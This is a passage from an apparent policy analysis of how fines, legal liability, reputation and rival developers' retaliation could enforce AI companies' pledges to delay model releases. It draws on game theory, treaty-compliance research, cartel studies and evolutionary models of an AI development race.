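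Even at p = 1, the maximum fine deters this company only if G is below $1.95 billion. At p = 1/2, G would have to be below $975 million, about five and a half days of its sales. The process is also slow. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and hear its reply, and the Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A developer could also release its model outside the EU first.

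American state laws come much closer to punishing a developer simply for breaking a promise, but their fines are tiny. California's SB 53 (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025) applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenues above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a framework describing how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, or face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If a developer's framework said it would wait six months before releasing a certain kind of model, California's attorney general could sue it for releasing the model after three months.

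The developer can avoid this by changing the framework first. SB 53 requires it to publish and justify any material change within 30 days, so the model could apparently be on sale for weeks before anyone outside learned of the change. Developers also have a reason to word their frameworks loosely, because they are then less likely to break them.

SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about compliance with the framework, which helps against secret defections. A developer that sold early access to a few customers while telling the public it was still waiting would have broken both rules. The ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, which should reduce false findings of violation. The act also protects employees who report violations to the attorney general, and their reports probably raise p more than the fine raises S.

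New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It sets maximum fines of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and violations include a developer's failure to comply with its own framework (New York State Senate, *Section 1427*, 2026). Illinois has adopted the same amounts in SB 315, which the state House passed by 110 votes to none (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026) and the governor signed on 6 July 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)*, 2026).

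Under the bill text from the Illinois General Assembly, a developer can be fined for failing to have an independent audit of its compliance, a ground for fines that California and New York lack. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) dates the first of these annual audits to 2028. A developer that skips the audit would risk a $1 million fine the first time, but it has good reason to skip it if an honest audit might stop a release worth billions. Illinois also charges $1,000 for each day that a developer fails to file a disclosure statement about its ownership and contacts, which would take almost three years to reach $1 million.

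The table compares these rules with the $20 billion required in the example, again assuming p is one half and annual sales are $65 billion.

| Rule | Largest fine | Largest gain it could deter | Does it cover a developer's own promises? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | $1.95 billion | $975 million | only if the breach also infringes the Act |
| California | $1 million per violation | $500,000 | yes, if they are in its published framework |
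| New York and Illinois, first violation | $1 million | $500,000 | yes, if they are in its published framework |
| New York and Illinois, later violations | $3 million | $1.5 million | yes, if they are in its published framework |
| White House Accord | none | none | no penalty |

SB 53 has no rule for counting violations. A prosecutor could argue that each day of an early release is a separate violation, but the maximum for 90 days would still be only $90 million, less than 1% of G. If New York and Illinois counted the same way, each could impose $1 million for the first day and $3 million for each of the other 89, or $268 million in all. The three states' fines would total $626 million, which at p = 1/2 could deter a gain of up to $313 million. The invented G may be too high, but these fines could deter a defection on their own only if it were at least about 32 times too high.

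Legislators had considered larger amounts. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes an earlier California bill, vetoed by the governor in 2024, that would have allowed penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train a model, and up to 30% for repeated violations. For a model that took $1 billion of computing to train, the maximums would have been $100 million and $300 million. SB 53 itself once had a maximum of $10 million, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. New York cut its penalties from $10 million and $30 million to the present level, partly to bring them closer to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. None of the earlier amounts would have met the deterrence condition in the example, but both states lowered their penalties while the developers' sales were growing quickly.

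Congress has not settled on a federal rule. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act, a House bill on advanced AI. The new version would override only less strict state laws, and would require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build their successors. Those disclosures and audits could make it harder to break a pacing agreement unnoticed. Anthropic has been lobbying for a bill that would let the government block a model that risked more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. Blocking a release takes away part of G, so the cash penalty may not need to be anywhere near $20 billion.

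The White House Accord has no penalties, and as Homeland Security Newswire points out, nothing in it changes the signatories' commercial incentives.

### False statements and lost reputation

General laws against deception may apply to promises that no AI law covers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has long brought cases against companies that broke their own privacy policies, on the theory that the policies had misled consumers. To treat a safety commitment the same way, the FTC would have to show that the company made a definite false claim and that the claim was likely to affect consumers' choices. The second point is harder to show for a release date than for a promise about customers' private data.

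A first case would probably not cost the developer much. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that the FTC could not use its usual route to court to recover money for consumers. The FTC also generally cannot impose a civil penalty for a first deceptive statement. The case typically ends with an order forbidding the company to repeat the deception. If the company then breaks the order, it owes a little over $50,000 per violation, which can add up to a large penalty for a company with many millions of customers.

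In the best-known example, Facebook accepted an order about its privacy practices in 2012 and agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion for breaking it. This was about 9% of its sales in the previous year, three times the percentage in the AI Act. Its shares still rose on the day the press reported the settlement, which suggests that investors had feared something worse. At 400,000 violations, the formula would reach the $20 billion in the example. But a company's first broken promise would lead only to an order, and Facebook's penalty came seven years after its order. The immediate threat to a first defector that has never been under such an order is therefore small.

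Shareholders can sue as well. In the United States, they must show that a company knowingly or recklessly made a false statement that mattered to investors, and that they lost money when the truth came out. Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia, which all signed the Accord, are listed companies, so their shareholders could bring such a case. A case based on the Accord's loose wording would be weak. It would be much stronger if the company had said it was still holding back its model after selling access to it.

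Damages in these suits depend on how far the share price falls, and news that a company has secretly earned an extra $10 billion by defecting may not lower its share price at all. The price will fall if investors expect fines, lost customers or a blocked release. Securities law therefore makes other penalties more severe but adds little where there are none.

Markets can impose losses large enough to matter. Lau and colleagues report that Nvidia lost roughly $1 trillion in market value in the days after its chief executive resigned in November 2026, during a scandal that also involved chip exports to China. The $20 billion fine is a fiftieth of that. But investors were probably reacting to the loss of a leader and the threat of tighter export rules, so we can't infer from this episode how they would react to a broken safety promise.

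Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, estimated that American companies caught misstating their accounts lost more than seven times as much through damaged reputation as through all legal penalties. These companies had deceived their own investors, who then demanded higher returns. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found little sign of a reputational loss for polluters, whose market value fell by about as much as the legal penalties cost them. Pollution mainly hurts people who do no business with the polluter.

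An early release of a dangerous model looks more like pollution in this respect, because customers get a better product sooner while much of the risk falls on others. Reputation could still matter with employees, such as those who signed the petition for a slowdown. If its best researchers left because of a defection, a developer could lose part of the lead it had defected to gain. A developer that lied to its customers or investors about keeping the commitment would be closer to the accounting cases. Regular public statements of compliance would therefore be useful, because a developer hiding a breach would have to lie in them.

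### Can a weak fine do more harm than none?

All the American fines above are far too small to satisfy the deterrence condition, and a small fine is not always better than none. In *A Fine Is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where some parents regularly picked up their children late. For four weeks the researchers only counted late arrivals. Six of the centres then introduced a fine of 10 shekels, less than $3, for parents who were more than ten minutes late. The other four changed nothing.

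Late arrivals at the six centres rose and settled at almost twice their earlier level. They stayed high even after the centres dropped the fine 12 weeks later. The usual explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping the teachers waiting, and that the fine turned lateness into a service they could buy. Gneezy and Rustichini also considered another explanation. Before the fine, parents didn't know what would happen if they were late too often, and perhaps feared that the centre would expel their child. The fine showed them that the worst consequence was a small payment.

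The second explanation applies to large companies more readily than the first. A developer's lawyers may not know today what would follow if it openly broke a promise made at the White House, and that uncertainty may restrain it somewhat. If a statute capped the penalty at $1 million, they could tell the board that the risk was negligible. Guilt may also restrain executives and engineers, but a company that has already calculated the value of a three-month lead is less likely than a parent to be held back by it. A suit by an attorney general is also more public than an extra charge on a monthly bill. The day-care result is therefore a reason for caution about small fixed fines, but only weak evidence that California's fine will cause more defections.

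Laboratory experiments can vary the size of the penalty while everything else stays the same. Tyran and Feld (2006), in *Achieving Compliance when Legal Sanctions are Non-deterrent*, put people into groups of three and gave each person 20 points. Players could keep their points or contribute them to a common pool, and each point in the pool earned every group member half a point. Keeping all 20 points left a player 10 points better off than contributing them, whatever the others did. The rule was to contribute everything. The severe penalty for breaking it was 14 points, more than the gain of 10, and the mild penalty was 4.

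Players contributed almost all their points when the experimenters imposed the severe penalty, but only a little over a third when they imposed the mild one, hardly more than with no penalty. The deterrence condition predicts both results. But when the groups voted for the mild penalty themselves, contributions rose to nearly two thirds. Players who saw that the others wanted the rule seem to have expected them to follow it, and to have become more willing to follow it themselves.

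Part of the difference may have arisen because cooperative groups were more likely to vote for the penalty. Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010) addressed this problem in *Institutions and Behavior* by having players vote on a fine that would turn a prisoner's dilemma into a game like the stag hunt. A computer sometimes overrode the vote at random, so the researchers could compare players who had voted the same way. The fine still increased cooperation more when the players had chosen it.

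Some penalties are imposed by the other players, who give up some of their own earnings to do so. Nikiforakis and Normann (2008), in *A Comparative Statics Analysis of Punishment in Public-Good Experiments*, let members of four-person groups spend points to reduce each other's earnings over ten rounds. Each point spent took away one to four points, depending on the group. People contributed more when punishment was stronger, and contributions came close to the maximum at the highest strength. When punishment was weakest, contributions fell from round to round, and the groups ended up poorer than groups that couldn't punish, because they had spent points on punishments that changed nothing.

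These groups were about as large as the group of six developers but differed from it in most other ways. The players were mostly students deciding alone over small sums, and nobody could win a permanent lead. A company has lawyers, shareholders and a board that may replace a chief executive who gives up billions to follow a norm. The finding that a penalty must exceed the gain should carry over well to companies, since they probably calculate more carefully than students. It is less certain that voting would increase compliance among companies as it did in the experiments.

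Letting signatories choose the fine would be most useful if the developers were in a stag hunt, where each wants to comply as long as the others do. By choosing a fine of, say, $3 billion, they would signal to each other that they intended to wait. In a prisoner's dilemma where G is $10 billion, a developer could vote for the same fine, reassure its rivals, and still come out at least $7 billion ahead by breaking the promise.

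## Punishment by the other signatories

Even if no authority can impose a large enough fine, the other signatories can punish a defector by abandoning the commitment too. When one of the six developers releases its model early, the other five release theirs, and the defector loses the profits that the agreement would have brought it in later quarters. Game theorists call this a trigger strategy. In its simplest form, each player complies until someone breaches the agreement, after which nobody ever complies again.

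This deters a developer only if it cares enough about later quarters. The discount factor, δ, is what a dollar due one quarter from now is worth today. Let C be what a developer earns each quarter while all comply, D what it earns in the quarter it defects alone, and R what it earns each quarter once all six race. Complying for ever is worth C/(1 − δ) today, and defecting is worth D + δR/(1 − δ). Complying is at least as good if

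δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − R).

The top of the fraction is G, the gain from defecting, and the bottom is the fall in the defector's income once the race begins. A chapter on environmental treaties published by the FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, gives the same condition for countries that share a natural resource. In its example of countries cutting pollution, the threshold is one half, regardless of how many countries take part.

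In the invented example of the six developers, C is $3 billion, D is $13 billion and R is $1 billion, so the threshold is 10/12, or about 0.83. A discount factor of 0.98 per quarter, equivalent to an interest rate of a little over 8% a year, is well above that threshold. Complying is then worth $150 billion and defecting $62 billion. On these figures, the threat of a race is a far stronger deterrent than any fine in current AI law.

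### If somebody can win the race for good

The result changes if the race can end. Suppose that each quarter there is a chance h that one developer wins for good, perhaps because its models have begun to improve faster than others can copy them. After that, developers can no longer punish each other by racing. A developer must therefore multiply its future profits by the chance that the race is still open, so δ(1 − h) replaces δ in the condition.

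| Chance that the race ends each quarter | δ(1 − h) | Value of complying | Value of defecting | Does the agreement hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.98 | $150 billion | $62 billion | yes |
| 10% | 0.88 | $25 billion | $20 billion | yes |
| 20% | 0.78 | $14 billion | $17 billion | no |

The agreement fails once h passes about 15%. The table also generously assumes that a defector is no more likely than the others to win. Suppose the winner gets $1 trillion and an early release raises the defector's chance of winning by ten percentage points. At h = 10%, this adds $10 billion to G. The threshold then rises from 0.83 to 20/22, or 0.91, and the agreement in the second row fails as well.

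The threat of a race therefore has the least effect on developers that expect the race or their own company to end soon.

### Punishing hard and briefly

In this example, the race does not have to be permanent to deter defection. Racing costs the defector $2 billion a quarter compared with complying. With a quarterly discount factor of δ = 0.98, six quarters of racing outweigh its $10 billion gain, after which all six signatories could go back to waiting. If there is a 10% chance each quarter that somebody wins the race for good, the punishment has to last nine quarters. If the chance is 20%, even a permanent race is not enough to deter defection.

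The punishment could also be harsher than an ordinary race. *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting* (1988), by the economist Dilip Abreu, shows how to get players to carry out such a punishment. His penal code contains one fixed sequence of moves for punishing each player. A player's sequence starts when it breaks the agreement or refuses to help punish another player, and restarts if it resists its own punishment. In an earlier paper on cartels, Abreu found that the most effective threat can be a short, ruinous price war followed immediately by a return to high prices. Each firm takes part in the war because holding out would only delay the return.

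If the six developers respond to a breach by cutting prices for one quarter until each loses $7.3 billion, and then resume the agreement, the defector earns $10.3 billion less that quarter than if everyone had complied. This just cancels its gain from the breach. A developer that stayed out of the price war would earn nothing that quarter and avoid the $7.3 billion loss, but the price war would be repeated the next quarter. It does better to take part and earn $3 billion the next quarter.

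With punishments of this kind, the threshold for the discount factor falls from 10/12 to 10/13, or 0.77. The agreement then holds as long as the chance that the race ends in a given quarter is no more than about 21%, instead of 15%. A price war also has an advantage that the model leaves out, because the five can cut prices on AI models they have already tested, whereas racing would force them to release new ones before finishing the safety work that the agreement was meant to protect. However, companies that jointly sold below cost to hurt a rival would probably face an antitrust case.

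### Why the defector may expect forgiveness

Both kinds of punishment also hurt the developers that kept their word. In six quarters of racing, the defector loses $12 billion, while the other five lose a combined $60 billion. On the first day of the race, the defector could propose that everyone drop the punishment and go back to waiting, and all six would gain by agreeing. But a developer that foresees this expects to earn $13 billion in one quarter and $3 billion in every quarter after it, so the threat of punishment no longer deters it.

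Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, built this objection into the theory. They argued that players who believe cooperation can last won't give it up just because one of them once cheated. A threat is credible only if the players would not all prefer to drop it when the punishment is due. The punishment must therefore leave at least one innocent player no worse off than cooperation would.

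This is possible in a two-player prisoner's dilemma. In Farrell and Maskin's version, each player earns 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat earns 3 and the other player earns −1. After a breach, the offender must cooperate for a fixed number of rounds while the other player cheats. The offender earns −1 in each of those rounds and the other player earns 3, so the other player has no reason to end the punishment early. If the offender refuses to cooperate, it earns 0 and the punishment starts again. It therefore does better to complete the punishment and return to earning 2.

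This method places limits on what firms can agree to in other settings. Farrell and Maskin found that when two firms compete by setting prices, credible threats can sustain the highest joint profit only if each firm gets at least almost a third of it, because a firm with a smaller share has too little to lose. In *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"*, Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019) later found a mistake in one of Farrell and Maskin's proofs and repaired it with slightly stricter conditions. The finding that cooperation can be sustained in the prisoner's dilemma doesn't depend on that proof alone, since the economist Eric van Damme had shown it directly.

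The same punishment is harder to arrange with six developers than with two, where the single punisher would have the market to itself and would be glad to punish. Suppose one of the six defects and has to hold back its next model while the other five release theirs as soon as they are finished. The five would take over the defector's customers but also compete with each other, and might earn $1.5 billion each per quarter. That is more than they would earn if all six raced, but only half of what they earned under the agreement, so they would rather forgive the defector. They could instead keep to the agreed wait themselves and make only the defector wait longer. This would cost them nothing, but the defector could then break the commitment again and earn another $13 billion.

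### How many signatories are too many

Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, studied treaties that no outside authority can enforce. In one of his two models, countries play a repeated game in which a threat to punish is credible only if they would carry it out even when they could renegotiate instead. He concluded that such treaties can achieve little when many countries share a resource.

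The FAO's chapter gives figures for a similar model, in which rich countries pay poorer ones to conserve species. The table shows the gains as the cost of conservation rises and its benefits stay fixed. The gains are in arbitrary units and are calculated for 20 rich countries.

| Cost of conservation | Most countries that can sustain full cooperation | Gain from full cooperation, compared with acting separately |
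|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 71 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 7 | 124 |
| 10 | 3 | 1,823 |

A treaty among 71 countries can last when conservation is cheap, but it adds almost nothing because countries would do most of the conservation anyway. A treaty would add a great deal when conservation is expensive, but no more than three countries can sustain one. Each country in a large group is responsible for only a small part of the problem, and the others can credibly threaten it only with small punishments.

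Six signatories can be too many, even though six is a small number for an international treaty. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Co-operation*, found that the largest workable group ranges from fewer than three countries for some problems to at least 200 for others. For the developers, the limit depends on how much the five would earn while punishing the sixth. If they would earn $1.5 billion each, six signatories are too many. If the defector were a market leader whose absence let each of the others earn more than $3 billion, they would have no reason to forgive it. The five would therefore find it easiest to punish a large developer, and might well pardon a small one.

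Punishment is also easier if the five can hurt the defector without fighting each other. In *Renegotiation-Proof Multilateral Enforcement*, Ali, Miller and Yang (2017) considered players who deal with one another in separate partnerships, where many partners punish anyone who cheats one of them. They found that the chance to renegotiate doesn't weaken this enforcement if everyone can see what everyone does. AI developers have such partnerships. Anthropic, for example, rents computing power from Google. A supplier can end a contract with one developer while the agreement among the others continues.

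### Punishing on weak evidence

So far the five have known for certain who broke the commitment. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, asked how a cartel can last when its members cannot see each other's sales. They see only the market price, which falls when a member secretly sells too much or when demand is weak. In their model, the firms agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price drops below it, they all compete freely for a fixed time before restricting sales again.

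In this model nobody cheats, but price wars break out whenever demand is weak enough. The firms must fight them even when they are sure that bad luck caused the low prices, because if they excused low prices, secret selling would be profitable.

AI developers may also have to judge each other on weak evidence. A rival's sudden rise in income could come from secret sales of a forbidden model or from a good advertising campaign. Suppose a secret defection sets off a general race with probability p = 1/2, and a race starts by mistake with probability e in any quarter when everyone complies. With the six developers' payoffs and δ = 0.98, a Green and Porter agreement would work as follows.

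| Chance of a false alarm per quarter (e) | Length of race needed to deter | Share of the time spent racing, though nobody defects |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 years | none |
| 2% | 4 years | 24% |
| 5% | 9 years | 64% |
| 10% | no length is enough | – |

False alarms weaken the threat because they make the agreement less valuable, so a defector has less to lose. The developers then need a longer race to deter defection, which lowers the agreement's value further. If the false-alarm rate is above about 6.6%, even a permanent race doesn't deter defection.

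For fines, the corresponding limit was 8.3% for each company. The difference is larger than it looks, because a race hits all six companies and a mistake about any one of them can start it. If each complying developer has an independent 1% chance of being falsely suspected in a quarter, the chance that at least one will be is almost 6%. Outside evaluators who can tell a secret breach from ordinary success would therefore be especially useful to signatories who can punish a breach only by racing.

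### The dispute over whether treaties need penalties

All these models assume that players break agreements because they gain by it. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, thought that countries rarely break treaties for this reason. More often, in their view, a government has chosen the reading of an ambiguous text that suits it, or it lacks the money and expertise to do what it promised. Some obligations also take years to fulfil, so a country on its way to compliance looks like a violator. Four years after the Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals was signed, only about half of its members had fully reported their consumption of these chemicals. Most of the rest were developing countries that couldn't do so without technical help.

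If these are the causes, punishment is a poor remedy. Chayes and Chayes preferred practical help, openness about what each country is doing, and better ways of settling disputes about a treaty's meaning. A government whose conduct looks suspicious has to explain it, and the others can examine each excuse until the government must either change course or admit that it is defying the treaty. Chayes and Chayes observed that even powerful states find this uncomfortable.

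The American response to the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk is an example of limited punishment. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty required early-warning radars to be on the edge of the country, but this one was about 700 kilometres from the nearest border. The United States objected for years and made progress on new arms agreements depend on resolving the violation, but it never seriously considered leaving the treaty. The Soviet government eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar. Under a simple trigger strategy, which ends cooperation after any violation, the United States would have abandoned the whole treaty over a breach that did not threaten its security.

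Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accepted that countries mostly comply with treaties and that penalties are rare, but doubted that this shows penalties are unnecessary. They imagined a school board member who counts wrong notes at concerts and concludes that cutting rehearsals has done no harm, when the orchestras have switched to easier pieces. Governments likewise avoid signing treaties they expect someone to break.

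According to Downs and colleagues, the punishment needed to enforce a treaty depends on its depth, meaning how far it makes countries depart from what they would have done without it. In their model, two countries charge each other tariffs of 100% if they have no treaty. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% needs only the threat of two periods of retaliation. Larger cuts increase the gain from cheating faster than they increase the benefit of the treaty, so they need longer retaliation. Even a threat to retaliate forever can't support a cut of more than about 37%.

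The history of trade agreements fits this account. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a country that lost a dispute could block the ruling against it, and the members used formal sanctions only once. When governments created the World Trade Organization in the 1990s, they made much deeper commitments and also removed this veto. Retaliation now goes ahead unless every member, including the injured one, opposes it.

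Downs and colleagues also found many cases of deliberate cheating under ambitious treaties. The Washington Naval Treaty, which took effect in 1923, limited the size of warships. Japan's cruiser *Atago* was 20% larger than Japan had announced, and two American aircraft carriers were about 3,000 tons over the limit of 33,000. Vague wording or lack of skill doesn't explain why these ships were oversized.

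Both sides of the dispute cite the treaties against oil pollution from tankers. From 1954 these treaties limited how much oil a ship could discharge at sea, where hardly anyone could check, and captains widely ignored the limits. In 1978 governments began to require separate tanks for ballast water, and almost every owner complied. Chayes and Chayes stressed that port officials could easily see whether a ship had the tanks. Downs and colleagues pointed out that officials could also detain a ship that lacked the right certificate. Detention cost the owner about $20,000 a day, far more than the usual fine. The case supports both sides, since officials used inspections to learn which ships to detain, and the threat of detention gave owners a reason to pass them.

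### Which kind of promise a pacing pledge is

The White House Accord's deadlines for hiring auditors are shallow in this sense. A company that misses the deadline has probably had trouble finding a suitable auditor, so advice and public reporting may be enough.

A pledge to pace is much deeper, because no developer would normally keep a finished model off the market for months. Inability is also a weak excuse for breaking it. Chayes and Chayes themselves noted that any state, however poor, can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, and any developer can likewise refrain from releasing a model. Downs and colleagues' argument therefore fits a pacing pledge better, and high compliance with easier promises shouldn't reassure signatories.

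Ambiguity remains a problem, however. In 2023 Google was among the companies that promised the White House to publish a safety report for each significant new model. In March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public but published no such report for several weeks. Google said the release was "experimental". It may have believed that this exempted the model, or it may have chosen a convenient reading, and the promise contained no definition that would settle whether such a release was covered. It would have been absurd for the other signatories to respond by racing, and even a fine would have been hard to justify.

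A dispute over what "release" means in a pacing pledge could be worth billions, so Chayes and Chayes' methods for settling such disputes would be useful, even though penalties are also necessary.

### Kyoto, the euro and price-fixing

Several past agreements had penalties that members were supposed to impose on each other or accept from a shared institution. The Kyoto Protocol limited the greenhouse gas emissions of richer countries from 2008 to 2012. A country that exceeded its limit would lose 1.3 tonnes from its allowance for the next period for every tonne of excess. Over five years, the extra 0.3 tonnes is equivalent to interest of about 5.4% a year on borrowed emissions. The country also had to consent to its next allowance, so it could bargain for a larger one or refuse any limit.

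Under the Kyoto Protocol, Canada had promised to bring its emissions 6% below their 1990 level. In 2009 they were about 17% above it. In December 2011 its government announced that it was leaving. The withdrawal took effect a year later, before anyone could formally find Canada in breach, so it avoided the 30% penalty. The environment minister said that staying would have cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars. The participation condition had failed because the other parties had no easy way to penalize a country for leaving. The Montreal Protocol, by contrast, restricted trade with countries that stayed out.

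Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016), in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the First Commitment Period*, found that all 36 countries that took full part in the treaty met their obligations, and that only nine had to use its trading schemes to do so. Downs and colleagues would expect this pattern. Many of the 36 were former communist countries whose emissions had collapsed with their heavy industry in the 1990s, so they could meet their limits with almost no effort. The United States, for which the limits would have been demanding, never ratified the treaty.

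The European Union's budget rules had a much larger penalty. Countries that use the euro had agreed to keep their budget deficits below 3% of national income, and a persistent offender could be fined up to 0.5% of national income, or roughly €11 billion for Germany in 2003. Germany and France were both over the limit that year, and the European Commission proposed moving them a step closer to sanctions.

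The finance ministers of the member states made the decision. France and Germany could vote in each other's cases, and several other governments had deficits that might soon put them in the same position. In November 2003 the ministers suspended both procedures. The EU's Court of Justice annulled the suspension the following year, but it could not make the ministers vote for the next step. In 2005 the governments loosened the rules.

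After the debt crisis, the EU reversed its voting rule in 2011, so that a fine proposed by the Commission stands unless a large majority of ministers rejects it. The change from GATT to the World Trade Organization was similar. But when Spain and Portugal faced fines in 2016, the Commission itself recommended setting them at zero, and the ministers agreed. A voting rule can stop offenders from protecting each other, but it doesn't help if the body that proposes penalties doesn't want to impose them. Six AI developers judging each other would have the same problem, especially if the two largest had both broken their commitments.

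Cartels are the closest commercial parallel. Their members promise to hold back sales, each can gain by secretly selling more, and no court will enforce the promise because price-fixing is illegal. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) reviewed many studies of cartels and found that they lasted about five years on average, although many broke up within a year. Cheating ended some, but new competitors and changing market conditions were larger problems. When costs or demand shifted, members quarrelled over how to divide the market, and many apparent price wars began as bargaining disputes.

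In *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2011), Levenstein and Suslow compared international cartels that competition authorities had prosecuted. Cartels whose members became financially unstable were more likely to break up, as the discount factor condition predicts. But cartels that retaliated against suspected cheats also broke up more often, while those with a scheme for compensating members survived longer. Retaliation may be a symptom of instability, because a cartel already in trouble has more cheats to punish. The sample also leaves out cartels that nobody caught, which may have needed no retaliation. Even so, the finding is a reason to be wary of relying on a general race as the penalty.

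Compensation also solves part of the renegotiation problem. In the citric acid cartel of the 1990s, a firm that sold more than its quota in one year had to buy from firms that had sold less. The offender lost money and the other firms gained it, so those firms had no reason to let it off. If a defecting AI developer had to pay the other five $10.3 billion in the following quarter, or about $2 billion each, it would lose its whole gain, and the five would lose money by forgiving it. The five could also keep waiting in the meantime. But the defector might refuse to pay, and the five could then threaten it only with the race, unless they already held its money.

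## A model of an AI race with pledges and penalties

The agreements discussed so far start with a fixed group of signatories. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, built a model in which developers decide whether to make a safety commitment, whether to keep it, and whether to punish a rival that breaks it. They asked whether penalties should fall on every developer that takes risks or only on those that had promised not to.

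### The race before anyone makes a promise

Two developers race to dominate a market with AI, and the first to complete W development steps wins a prize B. In each round, both choose to work safely or unsafely. Safe work costs c and moves a developer forward one step. Unsafe work costs nothing and moves it forward s steps, where s is greater than 1. The developers also share a market worth b per round in proportion to their speeds. Leaving out the prize, a developer earns this in each round:

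| | Rival works safely | Rival works unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Developer works safely | b/2 − c | b/(s + 1) − c |
| Developer works unsafely | sb/(s + 1) | b/2 |

With the paper's values of b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5, the top row is 1 and 0.6, and the bottom row is 2.4 and 2. Unsafe work gives a higher payoff whatever the rival does.

The risk of disaster is the only thing that may deter a developer from working unsafely. If a developer wins or ties after working unsafely in every round, it has probability r of losing everything it has earned. If it worked unsafely in half of the rounds, the probability is r/2. Nobody else loses anything in the disaster.

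Han and colleagues set B at 10,000 and W at 100, and they compare developers by their average payoff per round. Two safe developers finish together after 100 rounds and split the prize, so each earns 50 points a round from the prize and 1 from the market. Two unsafe developers finish in 67 rounds, which makes half the prize worth 75 points a round. An unsafe developer with a safe rival takes the whole prize, worth 150 a round. If r is 60%, unsafe winners keep only 40% of their earnings on average, and the payoffs per round are roughly these:

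| r = 60% | Rival works safely | Rival works unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Developer works safely | 51 | 1 |
| Developer works unsafely | 61 | 31 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma in which G is 10 points.

### Three zones of risk

The model has a population of 100 developers, who meet in pairs and tend to copy whoever earns more rather than calculate what to do. Occasionally one tries a different strategy at random. In a large population, if safe work earns more than unsafe work against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals, it is more likely to displace unsafe work than to be displaced by it.

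Since B is so large, b and c can be ignored. Two safe developers earn more than two unsafe ones if

B/2W > (1 − r)·sB/2W, which simplifies to r > 1 − 1/s.

Safe work spreads by imitation if

B/2W > (1 − r)·(sB/W + sB/2W), which simplifies to r > 1 − 1/(3s).

The left side of the second condition has only one term because a safe developer wins nothing against an unsafe rival. At s = 1.5, the two thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. If the risk of disaster is above 78%, developers work safely without any rules. If it is between 33% and 78%, unsafe work takes over even though they would all be better off working safely. Below 33%, unsafe work still takes over, but it earns all of them more than safe work would.

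The middle zone contains both of the games described at the start. Up to a risk of about 67%, a developer gains by working unsafely against a safe rival, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Between 67% and 78%, it would lose by doing so, as in the stag hunt, but unsafe work still spreads because a safe developer loses so much against an unsafe one.

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), which presented the original version of the race, also considered larger groups. In these groups, the middle zone grows and the safe zone above it disappears, because a larger group is more likely to include at least one unsafe developer, which wins. With six developers, the same comparison raises the upper threshold from 78% to about 95%, while the lower one stays at 33%.

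Han and colleagues also tried a strategy in which a developer works safely in the first round and then copies its rival's last move, much like the trigger strategies of the previous section. This barely helps in a short race. A rival that starts unsafely is half a step ahead after one round. Both then move at the same speed, so the rival keeps its lead and wins the whole prize.

### Why the penalty is lost speed

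In the 2019 version, an unsafe developer could be found out in any round and lose that round's market income. This penalty barely deters unsafe work when the prize is this large. At a risk of 60%, certain discovery in every round would lower a lone unsafe developer's average payoff from 61 to 60, still more than the 51 it could earn by working safely. A fine as large as the prize would deter it, but the model doesn't include one.

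In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020), the penalty is a loss of speed. When a safe developer sees its rival work unsafely, it slows the rival down from the next round on, but also loses some speed itself. It might do this by reporting the rival to the authorities or the press, or by refusing to collaborate with it.

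Suppose for now that the punisher loses nothing by punishing. A slowdown of 0.5 cuts the unsafe developer's speed from 1.5 to 1, the same as a safe developer's, but it still narrowly wins because of its half-step lead from the first round. A slowdown of 0.51 makes it lose. With a slowdown of 1.0, it moves at half its rival's speed and finishes far behind. A regulator would find less sharp thresholds in a real market, where a small difference in timing would rarely decide everything.

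Punishment can work even when the punisher loses as much speed as the rival. If both lose 1.0 of speed, the punisher stops moving and the unsafe developer wins after 198 rounds instead of 67. The prize is then worth much less per round, and the risk above which punishing developers displace unsafe ones falls from 78% to about 60%. If both lose 1.5, neither finishes, and the threshold falls to 33%.

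### Punishing everyone, or only those who pledged

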